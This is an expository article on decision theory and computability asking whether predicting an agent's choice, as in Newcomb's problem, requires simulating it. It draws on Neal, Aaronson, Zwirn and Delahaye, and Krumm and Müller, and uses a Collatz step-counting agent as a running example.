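# Whether Predicting an Agent's Behavior Runs an Instance of That Agent

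## What is the difference between running an agent and describing it?

In decision theory and computer science, an agent is any system that maps what it observes to an action, such as a person or a chess program. A predictor is a system that outputs a claim about what an agent will do before, or without, observing the act. A predictor might copy the agent, start the copy in the agent's circumstances and report what the copy does, which looks like running the agent a second time. It might instead ignore the agent's workings and rely on a record of its past behavior, which looks like describing the agent. Many methods fall between these two, and it is not obvious whether they create another *instance* of the agent, meaning another particular run of the agent's computation.

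### Newcomb's problem

The best-known setting for the question is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent can take either an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000 ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already predicted this choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the prediction.

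| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. Here that means taking both boxes, since the choice cannot change what is already in them. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Here that means taking only the opaque box.

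EDT and CDT can recommend different acts even when the predictor is only slightly better than a coin. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) uses R for the probability that the prediction is correct, and assumes R is the same whichever act the agent chooses. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000, so one-boxing is worth more when R exceeds 0.5005. Under CDT, the probability that the opaque box is full is the same for both acts, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at every value of R. A predictor accurate enough to produce this conflict need not contain anything resembling a copy of the agent.

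The usual statement of the problem does not specify how the predictor works. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, assume that the predictor builds some representation of the agent, which could be a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. These seem to be very different things.

### An agent that counts steps

A small program makes the methods easier to compare. The program is an agent facing Newcomb's problem, modified so that the agent receives a positive whole number n before choosing. The predictor also knows n. The agent runs the Collatz process on n, repeatedly halving the number if it is even and otherwise tripling it and adding one, until it reaches 1. It counts the steps and takes one box if the count is even or two if it is odd.

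Starting from 7, the process goes through 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2, and reaches 1 after 16 steps, so the agent takes one box. Starting from 27, it rises as high as 9,232 and reaches 1 after 111 steps, so the agent takes two boxes.

The rule can be stated in one line, but its results are hard to predict. The numbers on either side of 27 reach 1 quickly, 26 in 10 steps and 28 in 18. No one has proved that the process reaches 1 from every starting number, though computers have checked all numbers up to about 2.36 × 10²¹ without finding an exception. If some larger number is an exception, the agent would count forever when given that number and never take a box.

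### Output, function, algorithm and trace

When the agent receives 7 and the predictor correctly announces "one box", the two share an output on one input. If that were enough for running, "the predictor runs the agent" would mean only "the predictor was right". A program that prints "one box" for every number would be running the agent on 7, though not on 27, and so would a coin that happened to land the right way up. This is a very weak sense of running, but it is the only one that affects the payoffs, because the contents of the opaque box depend on nothing about the predictor except the act it announces.

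A stricter requirement is that the predictor share the agent's whole input-output function. Two programs compute the same function when, for every input, either both halt with the same output or neither halts. "The predictor runs the agent" would then mean that the predictor contains something that would have given the right answer for any n, regardless of how it finds the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate model of it to two calculators that must agree on 6288 + 1048. Such calculators share a function, though their designs may differ.

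This requirement raises two difficulties. First, whether two functions are the same depends on which inputs count. A table of the agent's acts for the numbers 1 to 1,000 matches the agent's whole function if the agent can only ever receive those numbers, but otherwise it covers only part of that function. Second, no general procedure can tell whether two programs compute the same function, a standard result that Yanofsky uses in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* to separate programs, algorithms and functions. A predictor could therefore compute exactly the agent's function even though no general method could confirm it.

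Yanofsky's example of the middle level is sorting. Quicksort and mergesort compute the same function, because both put a given list in the same order, but they are different algorithms. If running an agent means carrying out its algorithm, a predictor must reach the answer the same way the agent does, though it may use a different programming language and different variable names. This is probably close to what people usually mean by running a program on a different machine. It is hard to specify what counts as reaching the answer the same way.

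Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that "the same algorithm" has no precise meaning. Their main example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version divides and keeps the remainder. Another, closer to what Euclid wrote, repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, so it takes several steps to do what the first version does in one. Most mathematicians would call both "the Euclidean algorithm", but the subtracting version is slower, and a child who cannot divide could still carry it out.

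Blass and colleagues think that whether two algorithms are the same depends on what one wants them for. Someone who has to run an algorithm will care about time and memory, while someone who wants to extend it to polynomials will care about the idea. Even for one person with one purpose, they doubt that if one algorithm is the same as a second, and the second is the same as a third, the first must be the same as the third. Quicksort, for example, splits a list around a chosen element, which may be the median of a small sample. Enlarging the sample slightly hardly makes a new algorithm. But after many small enlargements the sample is the entire list, and finding its median is nearly as hard as the sorting it was meant to help.

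*On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) is more hopeful. It uses the name "Milner's algorithmic equivalence hypothesis" for the claim that some equivalence relation on programs does capture the intuitive notion of algorithmic equivalence. The relation it defines covers only programs that turn bit strings of one fixed length into bit strings of another, and is meant to fit intuition "to a reasonable degree". This is useful for those programs, but it hardly answers the examples about purpose.

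Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs. He considers translations that turn programs into programs and never change the function computed, whatever program they receive. The distance between two programs is the smallest k for which some chain of translations, each describable in at most k bits, leads from one to the other. The requirement that a translation be safe for every program matters when programs have an active compartment, an inert one, and a switch between them. Someone could write a different program into the inert compartment, letter by letter, and then flip the switch. The writing never changes the function computed, but the flip preserves it only if both compartments compute the same function. No general procedure can check this, so a translation that flips the switch safely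 has to carry a good deal of information about the particular programs involved.

Doubrovinski proves that there is no upper limit to the distance between programs for the same function. He also proves that, for any function defined on infinitely many inputs, no procedure can estimate the distance even roughly, not even one with access to a perfect solver for the halting problem (the problem of whether a given program ever stops). So closeness to the agent's program might be well defined even though nobody could, in general, determine it. The measure also has a weakness when applied to short programs. It allows a translation that changes only one program, replacing it with another that computes the same function, and the description of this translation need be little longer than the two programs together. Short programs for the same function are therefore always fairly close to each other,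 however different their methods, and the Collatz agent is a very short program.

The strictest requirement is that a predictor reproduce the agent's trace, the sequence of internal states that a program passes through on a given input. For the Collatz agent, a natural choice of state is the current number together with the number of steps so far. On input 7, the trace begins (7, 0), (22, 1), (11, 2) and ends at (1, 16). By this standard, a predictor that skips or rearranges states does not run the agent, even if its answers are always correct.

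This is much narrower than what most people would mean by "the same algorithm." Blass and colleagues describe a variant of Euclid's algorithm that replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number. Starting from (5, 8), the ordinary version passes through (3, 5) and (2, 3) before it reaches (1, 2), while the variant passes only through (2, 5). The two versions share no pairs between (5, 8) and (1, 2), yet both are called Euclid's algorithm.

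Whether two programs have the same trace depends on what we choose to count as a state. Another pair of programs in the same paper search a decision tree in a single step. On a natural reading, one looks up 7 values during that step, and the other looks up all 63 entries at the tree's branching points. A record of the states before and after the step is the same for both programs. The traces differ only if each look-up is recorded in the state.

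Output and trace may be less independent than they seem. In *Free agency and determinism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) propose the term "computational sourcehood" for the property a process has when others can typically reproduce its outputs only by simulating it almost exactly, step by step. If the Collatz agent had this property, a predictor that was right often enough would almost have to go through a very similar trace. Whether any interesting agent has this property is an open question.

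### Five predictors of the Collatz agent

The following five predictors all know n, and each announces "one box" or "two boxes" before the agent acts.

| Predictor | What it works from | How it reaches its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | The agent's code | Runs the code on n and reports the resulting act |
| Look-up | A table of the agent's past runs | Finds the row for n and reports the act entered there |
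| Class frequencies | Past runs, grouped into classes of numbers | Finds the class of n, such as its remainder on division by 16, and reports the commoner act in that class |
| Merged steps | The agent's code | Treats each tripling and the halving that follows it as one step, adding two to the count |
| Proof | The agent's code | Looks for a theorem that settles the act, such as "from 2ᵏ the count is k" |

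The predictor that uses class frequencies is a simple *learned behavioral model*, fitted to records of what the agent did without access to how it works. The one that merges steps is a *coarse simulation*, a step-by-step model that leaves out some of the agent's internal states. Merging is safe because tripling an odd number and adding one always gives an even number, so the next step must be a halving. Starting from 7, this predictor goes to 11, 17, 26, 13, 20, 10, 5, 8, 4, 2 and 1. It takes 11 steps instead of 16 and never holds the values 22, 34, 52, 40 or 16, but it counts five of its steps twice, so its total is still 16. The last entry is a *proof-based predictor*, which looks for a formal proof of what the agent's code outputs instead of running the code. Given 2¹⁰⁰⁰, it can predict "one box" without performing the thousand halvings.

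### What depends on the method

People disagree about whether any of this should matter to an agent facing the boxes. In the LessWrong post *Formalizing Newcomb's*, cousin_it (2009) claimed that the paradox disappears once someone specifies how the predictor works. One commenter replied that he would take one box under almost any method of prediction. Another commenter, the philosopher Toby Ord, thought that the method may well matter, and pointed out that a predictor with a perfect record could have calculated each choice in advance or just been lucky.

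Neal's analysis supports Ord because its advice depends on the predictor's method. When the predictor uses statistical patterns among people, Neal recommends taking two boxes. He argues that near-perfect accuracy would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. If a mind consists in what its states do and not in what they are made of, the simulated participant would be conscious and unable to tell that it was simulated, and Neal holds that even CDT would then favor taking one box. Aaronson gives similar advice in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, on the ground that the agent leads a "double life inside the Predictor's head". Both arguments rest on self-locating uncertainty, the agent's uncertainty about which of several indistinguishable instances it is, and both require the predictor to have actually run an instance of the agent.

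An agent's decision might also bear on a prediction even if the predictor contains no second participant who could wonder where it was. Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory, which holds that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the function it computes everywhere that function is computed. They describe Newcomb's predictor as "not literally implementing the same decision function", but say it has a kind of twin of the agent in its mind. In *Notes on can you control the past*, Soares goes further and says that a predictor that reasons accurately about the result of a decision algorithm thereby instantiates the algorithm "in the relevant sense", even if it does not simulate the whole person. In that sense, far more predictors run the agent than if running it meant reproducing a trace of its computation.

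If the agent is a person, there is also a moral question, because a predictor that runs the person's computation may create someone who can suffer. And if the agent cannot tell such runs from its own situation, whoever controls them may gain some influence over what it does. One standard need not settle all of these questions. For example, a shared function could be enough for a decision to bear on a prediction, while a second person would exist only if something close to the trace occurred again.

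## Can an agent be predicted accurately without being simulated?

A predictor needs very little accuracy to make EDT and CDT disagree in Newcomb's problem, and it can do much better than that by sorting people into groups. But some authors think that only a simulation could achieve near-perfect accuracy. If they are right, a predictor with a near-perfect record has probably run something like another instance of the agent.

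### Predicting from groups

Neal describes a predictor that someone could build with present-day methods. It records whether each participant was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall and has a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. These four facts divide people into 16 groups. The predictor then predicts each participant's choice using only data on how often members of their group take one box.

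The simplest rule is to predict whatever most members of the group do. One of Neal's examples has only two groups:

| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all participants | 80% | 20% |
| Members who take one box | 5% | 55% |
| Majority rule predicts one box for | no one | everyone |
| Randomized rule predicts one box for | a random 13.9% | everyone |

Of every 100 participants, 15 are one-boxers, with 4 in the large group and 11 in the small one. The majority rule correctly predicts only the 11 in the small group, or 73% of one-boxers. It correctly predicts 76 of the 85 two-boxers, or 89%. Neal wants the predictor to be equally accurate for both, so he has it randomize. It then correctly predicts 77% of each.

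EDT requires much less than this. In the earlier calculation, R only had to exceed 0.5005. More generally, it has to exceed 1/2 + K/(2M), where M is the amount the opaque box may contain and K is the amount in the transparent box. Even if M were only ten times K, the threshold would be 0.55.

The predictor still has to learn how often each group takes one box. People's answers to hypothetical questions may not match what they would do with real money, so Neal imagines an unscrupulous predictor that fakes a record of accurate predictions, convinces a sample of people that they face a real Newcomb's problem, and watches what they choose. If it could not have predicted their choices as accurately as it claimed, it claims a lower accuracy to a new sample, and repeats this until the claim is true.

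No one has done this, but an experiment that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992 suggests that modest accuracy is achievable. As Neal recounts, they told 40 people, falsely, that a computer program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions. 65% of the people took one box. Shafir and Tversky afterwards found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted, from those answers, the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. They chose the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably be less accurate on other people, but its accuracy could be much lower and still exceed 0.5005.

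The threshold matters only if the participant can apply R to herself, and she may know too much to do that. In a story Neal discusses, a predictor called Cassandra asks a philosophy graduate student only whether she is one. The student knows that nearly all philosophy graduate students take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, and EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both. Knowing her group is less of a problem if a participant has little idea how its members choose. In an example with two groups and R = 0.7, a participant who knows she is in the group that makes up a fifth of the population should think the predictor is about 63% likely to be right about her, which is still enough for EDT to favor taking one box.

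Neal also describes a predictor that does not examine the participant at all. It predicts that everyone will do what most of the population would do. Participants know that the majority is, say, 80%, but not which choice it makes. Suppose that a participant regards herself as typical and initially thinks either choice is equally likely to be the popular one. If she takes one box, she should put the probability that most people take one box at (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), which is 0.8. EDT again favors one box, even though the prediction is only a single bit of information about a whole population.

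When these predictors are right, they share only an output with the agent. Two members of the same group have the same chance of a one-box prediction, even if one decides at once and the other deliberates for an hour. The predictors do not compute the agent's input-output function either. Their data would not show, for example, what she would do if the transparent box held $900,000.

### Why near-perfect accuracy might need a simulation

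Smaller groups should allow better predictions. Twenty yes-or-no facts define more than a million groups, which is too many to survey one by one. Neal suggests a statistical model in which the facts and the choice interact only in pairs. It would need 231 parameters instead of about two million.

Neal doubts that this approach could ever reach an accuracy such as R = 0.9999. If the predictor measured the brain in more and more detail, perhaps down to the strengths of individual synapses, its description would soon match no past participant. General patterns among past participants would then be of little use, and the predictor would need to know how this particular brain works. Some people's choices also depend on accidents during their deliberation, such as whether a certain memory comes to mind or a pencil lead breaks during a calculation. Neal argues that to predict these people, the predictor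 would have to simulate their thoughts in detail, along with the room they are thinking in.

This argument's strength depends on how many such people there are. Suppose that a predictor without a simulation can only guess about a fraction h of participants, getting half of them right, and is always right about the rest. Its accuracy is then 1 − h/2, which reaches 0.9999 only if h is at most 1 in 5,000. It seems likely that more than one person in 5,000 would waver over a million dollars, so Neal is probably right about ordinary groups of people.

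But this is a fact about people, and other populations could be much easier to predict. Neal points out that perfectly rational participants would all make the same choice, which would make prediction trivial, and he excludes such populations from Newcomb's problem partly for this reason. He also quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who at first assumed that almost everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be about 90% accurate by always predicting that. Stalnaker was wrong about how people choose, but the method would work in a population where almost everyone did take both boxes.

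The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1979, in a passage Neal quotes, that "the potentially predictive process par excellence is simulation". To predict whether Lewis would take his thousand, one could make a replica of him, put it in a replica of his predicament and see what it did. An atom-for-atom duplicate would be one good kind of replica. This suggests that simulation would be enough for accurate prediction, but Lewis does not claim in this passage that it is necessary.

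Simulating an agent may not always be enough to predict it accurately. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown physical state exactly, so no predictor could duplicate a human participant perfectly. Neal thinks a simulation close enough to be conscious is probably possible in principle, but that for some people it would still have a significant chance of choosing differently from the original. An artificial intelligence on an ordinary digital computer would be easier to predict, since the predictor could copy its state exactly and run the copy on a faster machine.

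Modest accuracy does not rule out simulation. Neal mentions that the simulation could be excellent but a careless assistant could make random mistakes when filling the boxes. An agent who knows only that R is 0.7 therefore cannot be sure she wasn't simulated, though a less demanding prediction method is a more natural explanation.

### Is predicting one choice as hard as predicting everything?

Aaronson has an argument for simulation that does not depend on how many people waver. In complexity theory, a problem is complete for a class if any method for solving it could be used to solve every other problem in the class. Aaronson claims that predicting whether you will take one box or two is "you-complete", meaning that anyone who could do it reliably could predict anything else about you.

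His example is a participant whose mind wanders to a summer camp called Camp Kirkville, a counselor named Andrew and a forbidden candy bar. The three names have 27 letters in total, an odd number, so she takes one box. The trick works with any yes-or-no question she can answer about her own memories or feelings. If she resolves to take one box for yes and two for no, a predictor that foresees her choice has also answered the question.

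A commenter, Wolfgang, doubted that predicting someone's behavior requires a complete emulation of that person. Aaronson replied that he was *defining* a complete emulation of a person as anything that can predict the person's behavior. That definition makes the conclusion easy to reach but much less interesting, because a sufficiently long table of someone's responses would count as an emulation. The dispute is over whether such a table would be an instance of the person in any other sense.

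Wolfgang then pointed out that the predictor only has to foresee which boxes the participant takes, which might require predicting only a small part of her brain. Aaronson answered that she could base her choice on any inner feeling or childhood memory she liked, so anyone who could predict the choice should be able to predict all the rest. This argument does not need his definition, but it proves less than he claimed. A participant could make her choice depend on the answer to any question she can answer about herself, but it does not follow that her actual choice depends on all of those answers. Predicting the camper requires predicting which names will occur to her, which may be very hard, but it may not require knowing how she feels about her job. Another commenter, Cheshire Cat, added that people have limited computational power and cannot base a choice on just any fact about themselves.

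In reply to Cheshire Cat, Aaronson made a more modest claim. He said the predictor must be able to predict the choice and anything else that might affect it, and so must create another instance of the participant at least at the moment of choosing. Cheshire Cat agreed that the predictor should be able to tell what Aaronson would have for dinner, but not necessarily whether he would end up with an odd or even number of research papers. How much the predictor has to reproduce will vary from person to person. If someone settled on one-boxing years ago and never reconsiders, almost nothing may affect their choice. Wolfgang made a similar point when he joked that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether the participant knew and accepted it.

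A predictor may not have to repeat every step of a computation, even if the agent's choice depends on all of them. The Collatz agent chooses according to whether its step count is even or odd, so an error of one step would reverse its choice. It reaches 22 in three steps from both 28 (through 14 and 7) and 29 (through 88 and 44), so the total step count is the same for both. A predictor with a record of what the agent did on 28 can therefore predict what it will do on 29 without running it on either number. The same is true of 8k + 4 and 8k + 5 for every k from 1 upwards, since both lead to 6k + 4 in three steps.

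### A shortcut for every agent

The physicist Seth Lloyd has argued that no predictor can find a shortcut for every agent, and that any general method of predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decider does. He uses a diagonal argument, which takes any proposed method and constructs a case that defeats it.

Suppose a method can always correctly predict any agent's choice from the agent's program. For any number of steps T, we can write an agent that runs a copy of this method on its own program for T steps. If the method produces a prediction by then, the agent does the opposite. Otherwise, the agent takes one box. The method cannot produce a prediction within T steps, because that prediction would be wrong. So the method needs more than T steps to predict this agent, while the agent needs only T steps and a little extra for keeping count.

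A related theorem limits how much faster a general predictor could be than running the agent. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, show that no one can speed up a universal Turing machine (an idealized computer that can run any program) for all programs by more than a factor of roughly (log n)², where n is the size of the input.

These results concern methods that have to work for every agent. Lloyd's argument guarantees only that each such method is slow for some agent. The agent in the construction is unusual because it runs a copy of the predictor and then does something other than what was predicted. The Collatz agent does not use a predictor at all. Nothing in the argument requires the predictor to run a copy of the agent in turn, and it could use its T steps for something quite different.

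A predictor in Newcomb's problem only has to finish before the agent chooses. It can take as many steps as the agent, or more, if it starts earlier or uses a faster computer. Neal mentions using a strong gravitational field to slow time for the agent while the predictor finishes, though he concedes that this is utterly impractical.

### Computational irreducibility

Showing that a *particular* agent has no shortcut would require a different kind of result. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram proposed that some step-by-step processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find their state after n steps is to go through all the steps before it. He conjectured that most processes are like this.

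His main examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, a fixed rule determines the color of each cell in a row from the colors of the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbors. Computing the first n rows from a single black cell usually takes about n² applications of the rule. In the automaton called rule 158, however, every row follows a simple repeating pattern, so one can write down row n directly in about n steps. No one knows a similar shortcut for rule 30, whose rows look random.

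Zwirn and Delahaye argue that Wolfram's description is too strict if one takes it literally. A program could pass through slightly altered versions of all the rows and undo the alteration at the end. It would never visit the real rows, but it would not have found a shortcut either. Their own definition allows for such programs. It applies to a function f on the whole numbers, where f(n) might be row n of an automaton, and can be put in three steps:

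1. Take the fastest program that works out f(1), f(2) and so on in order until it reaches f(n), and find its average time per value.
2. Another program *approximates* this procedure if, on its way to f(n), it writes down a series of intermediate results from which a fixed decoding program can recover f(1), f(2) and so on. Each decoding must take much less than the average time from step 1, so that the decoder cannot do the real work.
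3. The function is computationally irreducible if every program that computes f(n) for all n approximates the procedure in this way.

Zwirn and Delahaye prove that if a function is irreducible in this sense, no program can compute it faster than the fastest program that computes all the values in order, apart from a constant factor. They also explain that irreducibility can't be defined by the complexity of the answer, because it depends on how successive values are related. A function whose only values are 0 and 1 always has simple answers but might still be irreducible. A choice between one box and two could therefore be irreducible in principle, even though the prediction is only one bit long.

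If the successive states of an agent were irreducible, any program that always got them right would have to pass through something very like the agent's trace. That would be a strong reason to think that an exact predictor runs the agent, and so would computational sourcehood, if any agent had it. But no one has proved that any of the obvious candidates is irreducible. The candidates Zwirn and Delahaye list are rule 30, rule 110, the factorials, the primes and even the powers of 2 written in base 10. Twelve years later, in *Explaining Emergence*, Zwirn (2023) still described the irreducibility of rule 110 as something to be proved.

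Zwirn said the same of Langton's ant, but its path from a blank grid eventually becomes easy to predict. The ant walks on a grid of white and black squares, turning left on white and right on black, and reverses the color of each square as it leaves. From a blank grid, its path looks random for about 10,000 steps. It then repeats a pattern of 104 steps forever, moving away in a straight line. According to Zwirn, no mathematician could foresee this from the rules without simulating the ant. Once the pattern has begun, though, simple arithmetic gives the ant's position a million steps later. So if the ant's behavior is irreducible, this must be because of what it does from other starting grids.

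The definition is also hard to apply to a single decision. If f(n) is the Collatz agent's act on input n, irreducibility would mean that predicting its act on 27 required something like working out its acts on 1 to 26. Running the agent on 27 involves no such work. If f(n) is instead the agent's nth state on input 27, the sequence ends after 111 steps, but the definition concerns functions with infinitely many values. As Zwirn and Delahaye remark, the fastest program for any single finite result is one that just prints it. A program that prints "two boxes" predicts the agent perfectly on 27, but the difficulty is in finding out that it is the right program, which irreducibility does not measure.

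Even an irreducible process can have many easy cases. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn 2013) gives a revised account, in which a function is strongly irreducible if there is no shortcut to its nth value for any n, and irreducible if there is none for infinitely many n. Placing a 1 between each value and the next turns a strongly irreducible function into one that is merely irreducible, since half of the new function's values are trivial to predict. So a proof that someone's decisions were irreducible in the weaker sense would not show that there was no shortcut to predicting her decision in Newcomb's problem.

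The definition also covers only programs that are always right, so it does not restrict a predictor that is right 99% of the time. A predictor may not need the details that make a process hard to follow. Zwirn cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some apparently irreducible automata have large-scale properties that one can predict without small-scale detail, though this does not seem to work for rule 30. A person's choice of boxes might be such a large-scale property of her brain, or it might depend on the kind of detail Neal and Aaronson describe.

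Finally, the theorem about speed holds in only one direction. If every program has to follow roughly the same path as the process, none can be much faster, but Zwirn notes that a program might take just as long without going through the same states. So even if someone proved that no predictor could work out a decision faster than the agent makes it, that would not show that the predictor had to run the agent.

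## When does one computation contain a copy of another?

Krumm and Müller's idea of computational sourcehood addresses whether a slow predictor runs the agent, which limits on speed cannot show. The idea concerns what a successful prediction must contain rather than how long it takes. To make it precise, they need a test for whether one computation contains another, and they spend most of *Free agency and determinism* looking for one.

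### The cook and the safe

Krumm and Müller begin with John Smith, a talented and emotional cook who might make any of several thousand breakfasts. Some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup, and on others he makes pho in memory of his travels in Vietnam. Suppose physics is deterministic and a computer can calculate it exactly. One evening, scientists scan John's apartment, including his brain, and prepare to simulate the night and the following morning. The simulation may not finish before breakfast, so they lock the computer and the scan in a safe before starting it to ensure that nothing John does that morning can affect the prediction.

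Krumm and Müller think the scientists would be wrong to tell John that his thoughts that morning made no difference because the state of his apartment the night before had already settled the computer's answer. In their view, it matters whether the computer also had to "think about John's late wife" in some sense. If it could have predicted the omelette by unrelated means, John has reason to worry. But if it could not, and if John is the collection of functionally relevant structures in his brain, whatever they are made of, then the safe contained another representation of John, and John settled the prediction too, whether the computer finished before or after breakfast.

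Krumm and Müller restate this in terms of Turing machines, which follow fixed rules to read and write symbols on tapes, one cell at a time. A universal machine can take a description of any other machine T and an input, and produce T's output. They conjecture informally that, for a large class of machines T, *every* universal machine that does this must pass through exact copies of T's successive states on most inputs, "in suitable form and at suitable time steps". If so, each machine in the class would be the source of its own actions. Krumm and Müller find it extremely hard to imagine how else a universal machine could work, apart from a few shortcuts for obviously inefficient programs.

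### Reading one machine's states from another's

A machine's *configuration* is everything about it at one moment: its internal state, what is on its tapes, and where it is reading and writing. A *read-out map* is a rule that turns a configuration of one machine into a configuration of another, or reports that there is nothing to read. Machine T′ *simulates* machine T if a single permitted read-out map passes this test for every input:

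1. Run T′ on the input and apply the map to each of its configurations in order.
2. Discard the moments at which the map reports nothing to read.
3. The results that remain must be exactly the configurations T passes through on that input, in the same order.

This definition allows T′ to take many steps for each step of T. Krumm and Müller know only of earlier definitions that match the steps one to one, and they consider this too strict for Turing machines. However, T′ cannot take fewer steps than T, because each configuration of T must come from a different moment of T′.

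The simulation relation is a *preorder*, meaning that every machine simulates itself, and if one machine simulates a second, which simulates a third, then the first simulates the third. To guarantee this, Krumm and Müller require that any two permitted maps, applied one after the other, form a permitted map. Blass and colleagues' doubt about chains of similar algorithms applies here too, because the definition must then permit chains of permitted maps of any length.

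Textbook universal machines pass the test easily. One by Hennie keeps a list of T's rules and a copy of T's tape on its own tape, with a marker showing where T is reading. In each cycle, it copies T's current state and symbol into a small buffer, searches the list for the rule that applies, changes the symbol and moves the marker. Each cycle reproduces one step of T, so T's configuration can be read from the machine's tape at the start of every cycle.

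Hennie's machine finishes with a coded version of T's output, which must then be decoded. If any computable decoding were allowed, a machine that did nothing would count as universal, because the decoder could take the description of T and the input, both still on the tape, and run T itself. Krumm and Müller avoid this by requiring a universal machine to write T's exact output on a separate tape, from which it can never erase anything. They compare this tape to John's observable actions and the machine's work tape to his brain.

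### Programs that waste their time

In the first formal version of the conjecture, every universal machine simulates every Turing machine. Krumm and Müller refute it with a program that, given an input of length ℓ, calculates the 2^ℓ-th prime number and then halts without any output. Adding internal states that the program never uses creates infinitely many variants of it. A universal machine could first check whether the description it receives belongs to this family and, if so, halt immediately. The machine would still be universal because it always gives the right output, but it would not simulate these programs because it skips the prime calculation.

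The second version therefore covers only a large class of machines that excludes trivial or extremely wasteful ones. It also requires a general procedure for working out the read-out map from T's description, so that someone could find the copy. Krumm and Müller leave the class undefined. It needs a careful definition, because excluding every machine that has a shortcut would make the conjecture true by definition.

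The trick of checking the description also shows how strong the second version is. Suppose someone writes a program that only predicts one particular agent, and that it is right for every input. A universal machine could check for that agent's description and run the special program whenever the description appears. If the agent belongs to the class, the special program must therefore simulate the agent too, and so must *any* program that computes the agent's function. Quicksort, for example, could belong to the class only if mergesort passed through quicksort's states. So an agent can have computational sourcehood only if there is essentially one way to do what it does. That may be true of John, but we could not establish it just by examining his brain, because it is a claim about every possible method of predicting his breakfasts correctly.

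### When the read-out map does the work

The conjecture also depends on which read-out maps are permitted. If the only permitted map is the one that changes nothing, a machine can simulate only machines that match it in every configuration. Even Hennie's machine would then fail at the start, because its tape contains T's description as well as T's input.

Permitting every computable map causes a worse problem. Krumm and Müller describe a *clock machine*, which ignores its input and adds one mark to its work tape at every step, forever. For any machine T, there is a map that reads the input from the clock's input tape, counts the marks, runs T on that input for the same number of steps and outputs the resulting configuration. This map turns the clock's successive configurations into T's. Since T could be any machine, the clock simulates every machine, even though it only adds marks. For example,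 with 27 on its input tape, the clock simulates the Collatz agent. After three marks, the map outputs a configuration in which the agent has reached 124.

Suppose that, contrary to the conjecture, some universal machine produced all its answers without simulating anything. Adding a counter to it would make it pass the test, so the test would fail to identify it as a counterexample.

Even if the map is limited to *linear time*, meaning time proportional to the configuration's size, the clock still simulates everything. This is a natural limit because the map needs at least enough time to read the whole configuration. The clock's configuration gains one mark with every step, so after t steps the map has enough time to run T for t steps, passing over one mark for each. Krumm and Müller think a stricter limit is unlikely to help, because the map would not have time to read what was on the tapes.

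### A simulation in code

Restricting the maps to simple ones can also exclude machines that plainly do simulate T. Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that works like Hennie's, but keeps most of T's work tape in code. Each cell has a key, which is either 0 or 1 and takes exponentially long to calculate. If the key is 0, the machine stores the cell's bit unchanged, and if it is 1, the machine stores the opposite bit. For each step of T, the machine does the following:

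1. It reads the current cell, which is not in code, and uses T's rules to decide what to write there and whether to move left or right.
2. It calculates the keys for this cell and for the one it will move to.
3. It encodes the cell it is leaving and decodes the one it is entering.
4. It erases the keys and everything else it used to calculate them.

This machine gives the same outputs as an ordinary universal machine and carries out every step of T. But at any moment, all but one or two of the bits on T's work tape are encrypted. A read-out map that gives T's whole configuration would have to calculate the keys for all the encrypted bits, so it would not be simple.

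Krumm and Müller present this as an informal argument that assumes that the map reads T's configurations only as the machine produces them and does not run T itself, that nothing else in the machine's memory helps to break the code, and that T's configurations have no pattern that would let the map avoid decoding them. The clock would not work as T because its tape contains only identical marks, so the map could count the coded cells and fill in the rest. A machine that counts in binary for a very long time is a better example.

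These assumptions seem reasonable, and the example is hard to dismiss. If the computer in the safe kept each of John's memories in code until he recalled it, it would still go through everything John goes through. So a time limit on read-out maps fails to exclude the clock and wrongly excludes the coded simulation. Zwirn and Delahaye's definition of irreducibility limits the decoding program's time in a similar way, and Krumm and Müller conclude that sourcehood needs a different approach.

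### Keeping nearby states nearby

In the final version of the conjecture, Krumm and Müller replace the requirement that the map be simple with the requirement that it *preserve structure*. If the map takes a configuration s of the simulating machine to a configuration c of T, then it must also take some configuration close to s to each configuration of T close to c. The map can still be very hard to calculate.

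Hennie's machine satisfies this condition. If two configurations of T differ by a few bits, changing the few places where those bits are stored turns one simulation into the other. The machine that works in code seems to satisfy it too, since each cell has its own key, and changing one bit of T's tape changes only one bit of the coded version.

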